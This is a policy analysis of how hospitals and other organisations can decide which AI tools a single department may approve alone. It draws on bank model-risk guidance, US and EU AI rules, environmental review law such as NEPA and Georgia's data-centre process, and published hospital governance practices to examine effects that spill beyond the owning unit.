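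The four conditions concern how much a system influences a decision, so they are little help in judging where its effects fall. Turning unstructured information into structured data is a narrow procedural task, according to Freshfields. But if twelve departments use the resulting records, an error reaches all of them, and the provider may not know that those departments exist. So a hospital that buys an exempted system still has to find out for itself whether the effects stay within one unit.

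A unit can also change the legal position of its whole organisation. According to Paul, Weiss, a business that configures a general-purpose model for an Annex III use may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. A team that set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants would be committing its employer to those duties, even if it thought of the work as a local experiment.

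### Whose losses count

A tiering scheme can sort deployments accurately but by the wrong losses. Banks have long sorted their statistical models by how much damage a bad one could do, and US regulators revised their advice in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

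The guidance sorts models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is the nature and importance of the task, and models for meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk generally rank higher. A material model needs more rigorous oversight. For an immaterial one, the bank may only need to record that it exists, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk in light of its materiality. Inherent risk depends on factors such as the model's complexity, assumptions and data quality.

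Materiality to the bank includes harm to outsiders only when that harm also affects the bank. Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets uses a model to choose which branches to close. Closing one branch saves the bank $400,000 a year but costs nearby shops $700,000 a year in longer trips to deposit cash, a net loss of $300,000. The bank could still reasonably class the model as immaterial, because the sums are tiny for the bank and the model neither meets a regulatory requirement nor manages a financial risk. If the shops moved their accounts elsewhere, part of their loss would fall on the bank and count toward materiality. Law can also make harm to outsiders count, because a model that checks whether lending is lawful serves a regulatory purpose even if each loan is small.

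A hospital that copied this approach would measure how much a tool could cost the hospital. That would be a reasonable basis for involving its finance director, but it would leave out the effects on patients whom ambulances take to the hospital across town. It could also leave out the effects on the surgical patients, whose longer waits may never appear in the accounts.

The guidance is more helpful on cumulative effects. It recommends assessing model risk for each model and in aggregate, including interactions between models, shared data or assumptions, and anything else that could affect several models at once. Canada's questionnaire scores only one project at a time. Each of the six clinics with the heart-tracing tool would pass an individual review, so a hospital would need an inventory of all six to see that together they overload cardiology. It would also have to add up the referrals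 itself, because the guidance measures aggregate risk in financial terms.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide how to govern them. Its principles apply to other kinds of AI model. A bank can use the guidance to place a conventional credit model in a tier, but has to devise its own tiers for an assistant that drafts letters to borrowers or an agent that changes their accounts.

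### How much a committee leaves to the unit

*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) describes a tiering scheme that went badly at a global financial services firm, called FinCo in the paper. The researchers interviewed 17 of its leaders in 2025. FinCo rated each proposed use of generative AI by risk. Regional committees reviewed low-risk and medium-risk proposals every month, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones every quarter.

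The scheme was nominally tiered, but even the lowest tier went to a committee above the business unit. One low-risk agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to gain approval. The committee met monthly, so waiting for the next meeting could explain only a small part of the delay. The researchers attribute the queues to fixed meeting schedules that could not accommodate the number of proposals. Staff even needed approval from both the legal team and a committee to use FinGPT, an internal platform that already blocked outbound internet traffic, masked personal information and logged conversations. Frustrated teams went back to unauthorised tools, whose use became more widespread than before.

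Another highly regulated organisation in the same research gave its teams more freedom. High-risk projects went to a full committee. Teams could run medium-risk projects on self-service platforms with controls already in place, and low-risk projects on their own if they used approved tools. Reviewers assigned the tier from a short form without waiting for a meeting. The organisation also had to review projects again later, and one leader said that "if this initiative really grows legs, we're going to revisit it".

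A third firm, also in financial services, placed a risk officer inside the teams working on its data platform from the first day. The officer linked the teams directly to the legal and audit departments during development, and the platform team later passed a full audit with no findings. This arrangement would suit the dialysis unit's dose calculator, which is dangerous but contained. It would help less with the bed model unless the officer were also responsible for the surgical patients.

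The FinCo case is good evidence that requiring a committee for every proposal can lead people to hide their AI use, so nobody can screen it for spillovers. The evidence for the lighter schemes is weaker. van der Meulen and colleagues report that organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy" practices, which give teams a few principles in place of comprehensive rules, halved the average time to make complex decisions. They do not report whether the projects that skipped committee review harmed other departments.

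Together, the schemes give an owning unit very different powers.

| Scheme | What puts a deployment in a higher tier | What the owning unit can approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Canada, 2023 directive** | A score above half the available points, after any deduction | Levels I and II, which need no approval from anyone else |
| **US banks, SR 26-2** | Exposure and purpose, which together determine materiality to the bank | Whatever the bank decides, since the guidance does not assign approvers |
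| **US agencies, M-25-21** | Any one of six kinds of effect, if the output is a principal basis for the decision | Whatever the agency delegates, possibly including high-impact uses |
| **EU AI Act, Annex III** | A listed use for which the provider cannot claim an exemption | Whatever its organisation allows, since Article 6(3) concerns the provider's duties |
| **FinCo** | A risk rating | Nothing, because even low-risk proposals go to a regional committee |
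| **The organisation with three tiers** | A risk rating | Low-risk projects with approved tools, and medium-risk projects on controlled platforms |

M-25-21 requires US agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and labeling a system high-impact does not move the decision to a particular higher body. The required safeguards include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who may work in the unit that wants the system. In that case, the unit can still give its own interests more weight than everyone else's.

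In the organisation with three tiers, the form-filling assistant would probably count as low-risk, and its team could start using it without a committee's approval. At the later review, the reviewers might notice that use had grown from 60 people to 600, but they would find the 20 hours a day spent checking the forms only if they asked the other departments about it.

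## How does environmental law screen projects for effects beyond the site?

For decades, environmental law has sorted projects by how far their effects reach. A railway, power line or data centre affects people beyond its site, and the authority that approves it may be responsible for only some of them. US federal agencies exempt whole classes of routine project from detailed review. European countries examine unclear cases individually and must warn neighbouring countries of serious cross-border effects. The state of Georgia sends very large developments to a regional body for comment but leaves the decision with the local government.

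### Excluding a whole class of projects

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major actions they carry out, fund or permit. An agency that expects significant effects must write an environmental impact statement. If it expects none, or does not know, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. A *categorical exclusion* makes both documents unnecessary for a class of actions that seldom do much harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) cites an official estimate that exclusions account for over 95% of NEPA reviews. NEPA governs only the procedure, so an agency may still approve a damaging project once it has examined the effects.

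*Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (Scarlett, 2026) is nonbinding guidance on how agencies should create and use exclusions. Katherine Scarlett chairs the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA.

The agency first determines that a class of actions, in the Act's words, "normally does not significantly affect the quality of the human environment". The Council interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not". An exclusion can therefore be valid even though a few actions in the class would do serious harm.

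The agency then writes a record supporting its determination. It can use earlier environmental assessments that found no significant effects, data on whether their predictions came true, another agency's similar exclusion, published research or the experience of specialists. A class of actions with negligible effects needs only a brief record.

The exclusion should state its limits in plain language, such as a maximum length of one mile or a restriction to previously disturbed land. The record helps the agency set these limits. If the earlier assessments found no significant effects only because crews worked at a certain time of year, the exclusion should cover only that time of year. The agency consults the Council, typically for 30 days, and publishes a notice.

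Staff first check that a proposed project fits the class and its limits. They then look for *extraordinary circumstances*, features of the particular project or place that make a significant effect more likely than usual. If they find one, the agency can still apply the exclusion, unless its own procedures forbid it, by concluding that a significant effect is still unlikely or by changing the project to avoid one. It should briefly record its reasons. If it can do neither, it prepares an assessment or an impact statement.

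Suppose an agency uses one exclusion 1,000 times a year, and 40 of those projects would have significant effects. If staff catch 30 of them, the other ten go ahead without fuller review. If staff only glance at the form, all 40 could go ahead. The system therefore depends heavily on who makes this last check, and that is usually the agency that wants to act.

Until April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Council's regulations required agencies to show that an excluded class of projects had no significant effect "individually or in the aggregate", and to let the public comment. The 2026 guidance makes public comment optional and does not repeat the requirement about aggregate effects. If each project in a class drains half an acre of wetland, each one's effect may be insignificant, but 1,000 of them drain 500 acres. Congress can also write an exclusion into law without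 showing that the projects are normally harmless, and the exclusion may remain in force even if they turn out to have significant effects.

### Taking down a power line in Oregon

The Bonneville Power Administration's *Categorical Exclusion Determination*, signed on 15 July 2026, shows how an agency applies these rules. Bonneville is a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest. The utility Idaho Power wants to build a 500-kilovolt line in Morrow County, Oregon, along a strip of land where Bonneville has an old 69-kilovolt line. To make room, Bonneville proposed to remove about 14 miles of the old line and its substation equipment, and give up its land rights on a Navy training range. It would also let a local electricity cooperative connect to the remaining line.

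Bonneville matched this work to three exclusions, which cover transferring property, changing transmission facilities and removing them. It then reviewed 12 kinds of possible effect, including soil, wetlands, noise and air quality. The work would disturb up to about 2.3 acres of ground, all of it temporarily.

Bonneville found that three kinds of effect had no potential to be significant as long as the work met certain conditions. The Navy range has known populations of the Washington ground squirrel and other species with special status under state law, so crews there must keep their cranes on existing roads and cut the poles at the base instead of digging them out. Bonneville scheduled the work for late summer and early autumn, outside the critical breeding season. The old line was eligible for the National Register of Historic Places, and removing 14 miles of it would end that eligibility.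 Bonneville counted this as an adverse effect on a historic property but resolved it under an existing agreement with preservation officials. It could still use the exclusions.

The determination ends by finding that the work fits the listed classes, that no extraordinary circumstances might make its effects significant, and that the proposal "has not been segmented to meet the definition of a categorical exclusion". Under an older version of the Department of Energy's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, segmentation can occur when someone breaks a proposal into small parts to avoid the appearance of significance. That version also required agencies to consider whether a proposal was connected to other actions with potentially significant effects.

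Bonneville gives no reasons for its finding on segmentation. The work is meant to make way for a much larger line, but the evaluation covers only the removal and the cooperative's connection. Another federal agency, the Bureau of Land Management, had reviewed the larger line in a full impact statement published in 2016. But the determination does not mention that statement, so a reader cannot check the finding from the document alone.

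A hospital department could split an AI project in the same way, perhaps unintentionally. It might first seek approval for a tool that predicts how long emergency patients will stay, then for a feature that ranks those patients, and finally for a link that puts the ranking on the bed manager's screen. Each request looks minor, and only the last affects surgical patients. If the department had to state on the request form what larger plan the request belongs to and who has reviewed the rest of it, reviewers would see the sequence at the first request.

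### Seven County and the effects of other projects

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the US Supreme Court considered how far an agency must look beyond the project it is reviewing. A coalition of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, acknowledged in its impact statement that the line would lead to more oil production, but did not examine the effects of the extra drilling and refining in detail. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 an appeals court set aside parts of the impact statement and of the approval, reasoning that the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production and that the Board had the power to reject the project.

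All eight participating justices voted to reverse that ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the five-justice majority held that courts must give agencies substantial deference on what a review should cover. It also held that courts cannot require an agency to study the effects of projects "separate in time or place", even if those projects are foreseeable and would not happen without the one under review. The other three justices reasoned more narrowly that railways must carry whatever freight customers bring. The Board therefore could not lawfully have refused this railway because of the oil, so studying the wells would not have changed its decision.

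An agency may still have to consider distant effects of its own project. If runoff from the tracks killed fish 40 miles downstream, the railway itself would have caused the damage, whereas a new oil well is a separate project. The majority acknowledged a "gray area" between these cases and told courts to defer to agencies there too. Agencies may also examine effects they are not required to consider. In *The Future of NEPA Review*, a panel discussion among lawyers, Page, Pidot and colleagues (2025) note that the Court did not fault the Board for identifying the drilling and refining.

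Supporters of the decision mainly point to delay. Fred Wagner, a panellist who had represented the railway's backers, cited estimates that an impact statement used to take four to five years on average. Congress has since set a two-year limit. Dobkin writes in *NEPA Narrowed* (2025) that lawsuits gradually widened the reviews, making them slower and more expensive. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects.

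Critics object to the Court's reading of the law and to the uncertainty it leaves. Kirti Datla, who had represented the environmental groups, told the same panel that the Act refers to reasonably foreseeable effects and that the opinion never discusses those words. She also found the opinion hard to reconcile with an earlier case in which the Court treated the housing that a ski resort would attract as a proper subject for review. Behimer and Courchesne argue in *NEPA Without CEQ* that the Court gave agencies too much deference. They say it took a standard from a case about long-term nuclear waste storage, where the agency was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and applied it to much more ordinary judgements.

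Justin Pidot, a law professor on the panel, doubted the decision was very new, since the Supreme Court had long sided with the government in these cases. He expected Congress and the executive to change NEPA more than the Court had.

Delay is a convincing objection to open-ended studies of distant oil wells, but a much weaker one to a brief question about what else a project will cause. The four to five years Wagner cites are for full impact statements, which are a small minority of reviews. A limit on length or time would also prevent delay, without excluding any kind of effect.

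Agencies are permitted to leave other projects out of their reviews, and some now normally do so. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026) states that the department should not ordinarily consider the effects of separate projects in its reviews, especially projects it does not regulate. CATF (2025), an environmental organisation, had urged the department to include cumulative effects where appropriate and to strengthen the safeguards on exclusions.

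If an organisation used the three justices' reasoning in its AI reviews, the emergency department could leave surgical patients out of its review of the bed model, even though the effect on them is the reason for higher review. The organisation would therefore need to add a rule that a unit leaving out an effect because it lies beyond the unit's authority must report that effect to a body that does have authority.

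### Screening and notification in Europe

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, adopted in 2011 and amended in 2014, divides projects into two lists. Those in Annex I, such as motorways and large airports, always need an assessment. For those in Annex II, such as industrial estates and wind farms, each country decides whether an assessment is needed by examining projects case by case, setting thresholds, or both. Whichever it chooses, it must consider the Annex III criteria, which cover the project itself, the sensitivity of its location and the likely effects.

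Several of these criteria directly concern spillovers. They include the size of the area and population affected, whether the effects cross a border, and whether they would add to those of other existing or approved projects. An authority screening the seventh quarry in a valley therefore has to consider the six already there, which the US Department of Energy would ordinarily leave out.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has also refused to let countries avoid assessments by dividing projects into small parts. In 1999 it ruled against Ireland, which had used area alone to decide which forestry and peat extraction projects needed assessment. A small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place, and under Ireland's thresholds a series of small projects could avoid assessment even if their combined effect was large. In 2004 the Court held that Spain should have assessed a section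 of about 13 kilometres of the railway between Valencia and Tarragona. Otherwise, a government could avoid assessing a long railway by building it in short sections.

A 2009 case concerned a power line between Italy and Austria. The directive requires an assessment for high-voltage lines longer than 15 kilometres, and only about seven kilometres of this one would be in Austria. The Court held that Austria had to assess the project anyway, because the threshold applied to the length of the whole line.

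Bonneville found that nobody had divided the work to qualify for an exclusion, a test that depends on the agency's purpose. Under the European cases, the combined effect can be enough, whatever anyone intended. The European approach suits an organisation that reviews AI tools, because departments seldom coordinate their purchases. The six clinics that each bought the heart-tracing tool were not trying to evade review, but cardiology would still have a waiting list.

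The Espoo Convention, a 1991 United Nations treaty, applies when a country plans a listed activity that is likely to cause significant harm across a border. That country must notify the affected countries as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. People in the affected countries can comment, and the governments consult each other. The country where the project would be built must take the results into account but makes the final decision itself, which fits the preference for local decisions known as subsidiarity. NEPA, by contrast, does not apply to agency activities whose effects fall entirely outside US jurisdiction.

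The convention also covers cases where the country planning the project fails to notice or admit the harm. A country that has received no notice but believes the project would affect it can demand an exchange of information and, if the two countries still disagree, take the question to an inquiry commission. An equivalent rule in a hospital would let the surgeons ask for higher review of the bed model even if the emergency department had answered no to every screening question. The surgeons would first have to know about the model, so the hospital would need to publish a list of proposed tools.

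### Georgia's data centres

In Georgia, counties and cities decide whether to allow a new data centre, although neighbouring communities may share the centre's water and power supply. The Georgia Department of Community Affairs' *Synopsis of Rules Regarding the Developments of Regional Impact Process* describes a procedure for large developments likely to affect people outside the local government's area. A regional commission decides whether a project meets the thresholds. If it does, the commission collects information about the likely effects and lets neighbouring governments comment. The host government still makes the final decision.

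This procedure broke down when commissions had to classify data centres. The Current GA, a local news outlet, reported that some of the state's 12 regional commissions treated them as industrial developments and others as commercial ones. Some did not process them at all because the buildings seemed to fit neither category. The Georgia Department of Community Affairs notes that data centres do not necessarily generate much traffic or employ many people on site. Whether neighbours received any warning therefore depended on which commission handled the project.

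The department paused reviews of data centres in June 2025 and adopted new rules in November. During the pause, Twiggs County, which has about 8,000 residents, approved a data centre on about 300 acres. The Georgia Recorder's *Data center ‘gold rush’ pits local officials’ hunt for new revenue* reports that the developer told commissioners in September that waiting "would kill" the project, without explaining how. The developer's documents omitted the floor area and the amount of water the site would need, both of which a regional review would have required.

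Residents sued, arguing that the county's own ordinances required the review and that commissioners had voted without the facts. The county's lawyer replied that the requirement did not apply while the state had paused the process. In its response to the lawsuit that December, the county denied that it had acted in haste or that the residents had a substantial interest in the decision.

The financial terms help explain why a county might not want to wait. The developer guaranteed at least $175 million in property tax and offered $100,000 each to the school district and the county. That money would stay in Twiggs County, while any strain on the power grid or a shared water source would extend beyond the county. One of the residents who sued told the Georgia Recorder that nobody was tracking how many such facilities the state could support.

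DeKalb County responded to the same uncertainty by halting new applications and later extended the halt to June 2026. The two counties had similar powers but made opposite choices because the state did not specify what should happen to projects during its pause. A hospital would face the same problem if its AI committee stopped meeting for five months to rewrite its rules. It would need to announce in advance whether departments could approve their own tools during that time or had to wait.

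The new rules created a category for technological facilities, so the commissions no longer have to classify them as industrial or commercial. A data centre now goes to regional review if it has at least 500,000 square feet of floor space, or at least 300,000 in the urban and suburban parts of the Atlanta region. Some commenters on the draft wanted the lower threshold to apply everywhere.

Floor area is a convenient threshold because it appears on the building plans and a developer can't easily understate it, but it is a weak guide to electricity and water use. The power drawn per square foot varies greatly with the equipment, so two data centres of the same size can use very different amounts of electricity.

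| | Floor area | Power per square foot | Total power | Regional review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older equipment, thinly spread** | 520,000 sq ft | 100 watts | 52 megawatts | Yes, anywhere in Georgia |
| **Newer equipment, densely packed** | 280,000 sq ft | 300 watts | 84 megawatts | No |

The smaller building would use over 60% more electricity but fall below even the lower threshold. Total power can also rise after approval with no change in floor area, because data centres replace their equipment every few years. Water use depends largely on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling needs far more water than a system that recirculates it, although recirculation can use more electricity.

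Georgia's rule for commercial developments is tied more closely to a project's effects than a floor-area threshold is, since it requires a review of any development expected to generate 10,000 or more vehicle trips a day. The state could set similar thresholds for data centres in megawatts of power and gallons of water. The new rules already require developers to estimate both, but as part of a regional review triggered by floor area. A trigger rule could combine thresholds for floor area, power and water. The power and water estimates would be less certain than the floor area, and developers would have some reason to keep them low.

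AI policies often rely on similar substitutes, such as the price of a contract or the number of users. The form-filling assistant might cost very little and be registered to a single team, and neither fact would show how much of other departments' time it takes up. A question about how much time other people will spend on the tool's output would be harder to answer but would measure the effect more directly.

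Even a review that everyone agrees is necessary has limited power in Georgia. According to The Current GA, a state official said that the regional commissions and the state board "are not weighing in positive or negative" on any project, and that the decision is entirely local. A review can still bring out important facts. A report for a proposed data centre in Forsyth, a city of about 4,300 people, projected that the centre would use 1.5 million gallons of water a day, or about 350 gallons per resident. Officials from surrounding Monroe County responded that the city had recently struggled to supply its existing customers, and that providing that much water would require major new infrastructure in three jurisdictions.

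Without the review, Monroe County might have learned of the demand for water only after Forsyth had approved the project. But Forsyth remains free to accept the tax revenue and disregard the objection. An advisory review therefore works well when the host does not know about a spillover, but poorly when the host gains too much from the project to care. In that case, neighbours need either a binding decision by a body responsible for both sides or compensation for their losses.

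### Applying the approach to government software

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) adapts this kind of screening to software that makes or supports decisions by public authorities. The rules are a proposal that legislators inside or outside the European Union could adopt. They provide for one list of systems that always need an impact assessment and another of systems that never do. Systems on neither list go through a screening questionnaire.

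The institute left both lists blank because it considered their contents a political choice, but it suggests facial recognition, systems that determine eligibility for social security and certain kinds of predictive policing for the list of systems that always need assessment. The list of systems that never need it would contain those so widely established that their risks are well known and easy to manage, and those unsuited to public scrutiny, mainly in national security. Because of this second group, a system on the "never" list is not necessarily harmless, and its effects are not necessarily contained.

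An exclusion under NEPA would be harder to create than an entry on the "never" list, because an agency is supposed to support an exclusion with a record of what similar projects did, and the model rules don't require such a record. A hospital that wanted to approve some AI tools by class could combine the two approaches by keeping a list that everyone can read and supporting each entry with evidence of where earlier tools had effects.

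The questionnaire would use an additive score modelled on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment to place a system at low, substantial or high risk. In the institute's examples, an irreversible effect adds three or more points, and consulting affected communities about fairness subtracts one. If another authority has already assessed the same system, the score drops by 10, or by 20 if the context was also the same.

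The institute makes this large deduction because it reasons that a system poses less risk once it is in wide use. That is plausible for software faults, which earlier users may have found and reported, but wrong for effects that build up on a shared resource. The sixth clinic to buy the heart-tracing tool could subtract 20 points for following the other five, even though its purchase pushes cardiology past its capacity.

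Other parts of the European Law Institute's proposal deal better with spillovers. The authority that wants the system fills in the questionnaire itself, but must publish its answers within two weeks and send them to an independent supervisor. The assessment must describe how the system interacts with other public authorities' systems. For high-risk systems, an independent expert board audits the assessment, and other authorities likely to be concerned have a right to comment, much as countries do under the Espoo Convention. If a superior authority tells its subordinates to use a system, the superior authority is responsible for assessing it. A health ministry that required every hospital to use the bed model would therefore have to examine the combined effect.

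The authority that proposes the system still makes the decision, as with NEPA and Georgia's regional reviews. The supervisor can act against an authority that uses a system without a proper assessment, but the assessment does not give anyone the power to refuse a system because its effects are bad.

### Software has no fixed site

Many written limits on categorical exclusions depend on a project's physical location and size. An official can check on a map whether a project is "less than one mile in length", or draw a circle around a quarry and see whose houses are inside. Neighbours can also see the machines arrive.

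Software's effects spread through shared lists, records and working time, so they can reach people far from the computer it runs on. The bed model might run in the emergency department but make a patient on a ward three floors up wait longer. Written limits for such a tool would have to cover its outputs, permissions and shared resources. For the meeting summariser, a limit might read "recordings of the department's own staff, saved only in the department's folder".

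A second department can also start using a colleague's AI tool in an afternoon at almost no cost, whereas a second railway needs land, money and its own approval. People outside the two departments may not notice that the tool has spread.

Changes after approval pose another difficulty. Bonneville plans to leave some disconnected sections of its old line standing, and says it would carry out a new environmental review before deciding to remove any of them. The line won't change on its own in the meantime, but an AI supplier can replace the model behind a tool overnight without anyone in the owning unit making a decision. Physical projects change too, as the replacement of data-centre equipment shows, but usually more slowly and at a cost that someone has to authorise.

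The model rules therefore require repeated reviews. An authority must review its system if there are signs of a substantial harm that the assessment did not identify. Changes to the system, its setting or the staff who use it are reasons to look for such harm. The authority must also review the system after six months of use, unless it has done so recently, and every two years after that. A tool that works badly from the first day could run for six months before anyone reviews it. The form-filling assistant's owner might have seen no sign of harm in that time, because other people lost the hours.

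Software is easier to remove than a railway, because a unit can often withdraw it the same day. A hospital can therefore accept a somewhat higher chance of approving the wrong tool if the people affected outside the unit know whom to tell and that person has the authority to switch it off.

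## Which AI tools can a hospital department approve alone?

A hospital department can approve very few AI tools alone, judging by the approval paths that US hospitals have made public. The department typically proposes a tool and takes responsibility for running it, while a central reviewer or committee decides whether to approve it. The paths differ mainly in how closely reviewers examine a low-risk tool.

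### From request to decision

Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, requires a structured evaluation of every AI use case, whether its own staff or a vendor developed the tool. Reviewers consider clinical impact, risk to patients, privacy and fit with the network's priorities. A steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on AI and automation manage every tool. In describing the process, the network does not specify which of them gives final approval. Under this process, physiotherapy's meeting summariser and the emergency department's bed model would both need a central evaluation.

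Advocate Health, a large system in the Southeast and Midwest, has a shorter path for low-risk tools. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, describe its main steps:

1. The *business owner*, the leader responsible for deploying the tool, fills in an intake form. It covers the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the risks (including the worst case), the evidence on performance and any approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For a clinical tool, the business owner must be a clinical leader.
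2. A reviewer with training in data science applies a checklist that identifies low-risk tools.
3. Other tools get an in-depth review of their development, validation, performance, fairness, usefulness and legal compliance.
4. Each tool receives a rating of low, moderate or high risk for its intended use, and a plan for monitoring it and informing its users.
5. Cases that need escalation go to an institutional body with ethical, legal, technical, operational and clinical expertise and the authority to act.

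The department supplies the facts and the reviewer rates the tool, whereas a Canadian federal department rates its own tool when it completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The reviewer still depends on what the business owner thinks to mention. For example, an emergency physician asked for the bed model's worst case might describe a very sick emergency patient being ranked too low, but not think of the surgical ward.

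The framework includes tools unrelated to clinical care. It excludes simple scoring or rule-based tools that users can judge for themselves, physical medical devices containing AI, and approved research in which participants consent to the use of AI. The first two exclusions are reasonable for safety but can miss spillovers. Any doctor could check a rule that puts emergency patients over 75 at the top of the bed list, but surgical patients would still wait longer. FDA regulation of a heart-tracing machine with built-in AI does not cover whether cardiology can handle the extra referrals. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends in *AI Governance* that hospitals explicitly define "governable AI". That definition can matter as much as the questions on the form.

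*AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, by Batchelder and Dale, describes how the AI committee at North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, handles requests. The hospital is a critical access hospital, a US category for small rural hospitals. Dale co-chairs the committee, and Batchelder is a consultant whose firm sponsored the article, so it is not an independent assessment.

The request form covers the tool's functions, benefits, risks, cost, personal data, data sources, links to other systems, human oversight and business owner. The committee then classes the tool as clinical, operational, administrative, embedded in an approved system, or potentially low-risk and suitable for the fast track. The fast track is for administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis, clinical decision support or other direct decisions about patient care. The vendor completes a separate questionnaire on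 topics including validation, security and bias testing. The committee can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, and gives its reasons in writing.

Intermountain Health, with 33 hospitals and more than 400 clinics, comes closest to local approval. Cross-functional groups called PULSE teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects within their own domains, without a separate AI committee. They aim to decide on each idea within 30 days. *Avoiding Missteps*, from the American Hospital Association (AHA), reports this arrangement as Intermountain's chief executive described it at a conference.

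A domain is much larger than a department. A clinical team responsible for both emergency care and surgery could weigh the bed model's effects on each, but a billing tool that gives doctors more paperwork would affect more than one domain.

| Health system | Information at intake | Who sorts requests | Who decides | What leads to fuller review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hackensack Meridian** | Clinical impact, patient risk, privacy, priorities | Central AI bodies | Central AI bodies | Every use case gets a structured evaluation |
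| **Advocate Health** | Purpose, benefits, worst case, evidence, FDA approvals | A reviewer trained in data science | Central reviewers, with escalation to an institutional body | Not passing the low-risk checklist |
| **North Country** | Functions, data, links, oversight, owner, cost, risks | The AI committee | The AI committee | Any part in clinical decisions |
| **Intermountain** | Fit with mission, risks, legal compliance | The domain's team | The domain's team | No referral rule reported |

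None of these intake lists includes a direct question about the work a tool will create for other departments. North Country's item on links to other systems would reveal a data feed but not a longer queue in another department. Advocate's later review is more likely to find such a queue, because Wells and colleagues count resource use and unintended consequences as part of usefulness.

### Safety practices and national standards

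In the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's white paper *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), Joyce, Economou and Silcox conclude that hospitals have no widely adopted organisational practices for keeping patients safe when they use clinical AI. Many health systems lack the expertise and information to anticipate the risks, and it is often unclear who is accountable for a particular tool. The paper draws on a workshop held on 30 September 2025 with 28 listed participants, and on individual conversations with representatives of other health systems and people who influence policy.

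Only nine of the 28 participants worked for health systems. The others came mainly from technology companies, government agencies, and policy or professional organisations. The paper therefore reports informed opinion and cannot show what proportion of hospitals lack a given practice. It covers only clinical tools, so it offers little evidence on billing or staff scheduling. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), states that 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI and fewer than 30% have formal governance frameworks, but gives no source for either figure.

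Joyce and colleagues recommend separating the team that deploys a tool from the team that oversees it, with no members in common if possible. That would prevent the emergency department from reviewing its own bed model.

They also describe the process at Bryan Health, where a workgroup decides whether a proposal needs full review. If it does, five subgroups (clinical, technology and security, legal, quality, and data analytics) each complete a 12-question assessment. The workgroup combines the results into one risk profile for the team introducing the tool. Sixty questions are a lot for a tool that summarises meetings, so the value of this system depends heavily on how well the workgroup decides which proposals need full review.

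At Duke Health, staff can flag AI involvement when they report a safety event. A separate central record covers other concerns, including tools that do not fit the way people work. The form-filling assistant would never cause a safety event, but staff in other departments could use this record to report the time they lose because of it.

The main national guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient advocates and technology companies. Their *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025, has seven elements:

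- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- quality monitoring
- voluntary reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- training

The guidance covers scheduling, documentation, coding and billing as well as clinical care. It recommends formal oversight but does not require a separate AI committee, and leaves each hospital to decide who approves which tools. It suggests including representatives of the affected staff and patients in that oversight, so a surgical nurse could join a discussion of the bed model.

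In May 2026, CHAI released eight playbooks, developed with more than 100 healthcare organisations, to help hospitals apply such guidance (CHAI, 2026). The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the programme assesses an organisation's governance and does not certify individual products or uses. Certification therefore does not show that anyone has checked how a particular tool affects other departments.

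*Healthcare Organization Management* (HSI, 2025), or ANSI/HSI 2800:2025, became an American National Standard on 17 December 2025 (Healthcare Standards Institute [HSI], 2026). It appears to be the first such standard on the governance of AI in healthcare organisations, since the earlier one described by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) mainly defines terms. It covers AI from development and purchasing through to monitoring. HSI says it calls for board oversight and makes the chief executive accountable for AI across clinical, administrative and operational work. An accountable chief executive can still let departments approve some tools, provided someone sets the limits.

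### Clinical and administrative tools

North Country's fast track reflects the common practice of giving clinical tools full central review and administrative tools a lighter check or local approval. This division is easy to apply and directs scarce clinical expertise to tools that could injure someone. But a tool's closeness to patient care is a poor guide to whether its effects stay in one department.

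*Scheduling* tools can delay patients in other departments, even though they look administrative. Suppose a clinic uses AI to fill its quietest appointment times, and many of its patients need a blood test afterwards. The hospital's laboratory can take blood from 20 people an hour and already receives 14 an hour from elsewhere. The clinic used to send four people in its busiest hour but now sends nine, so three people have to wait, possibly including patients from departments that have never used the tool. The clinic's own figures would show fuller appointment lists but not the delays at the laboratory.

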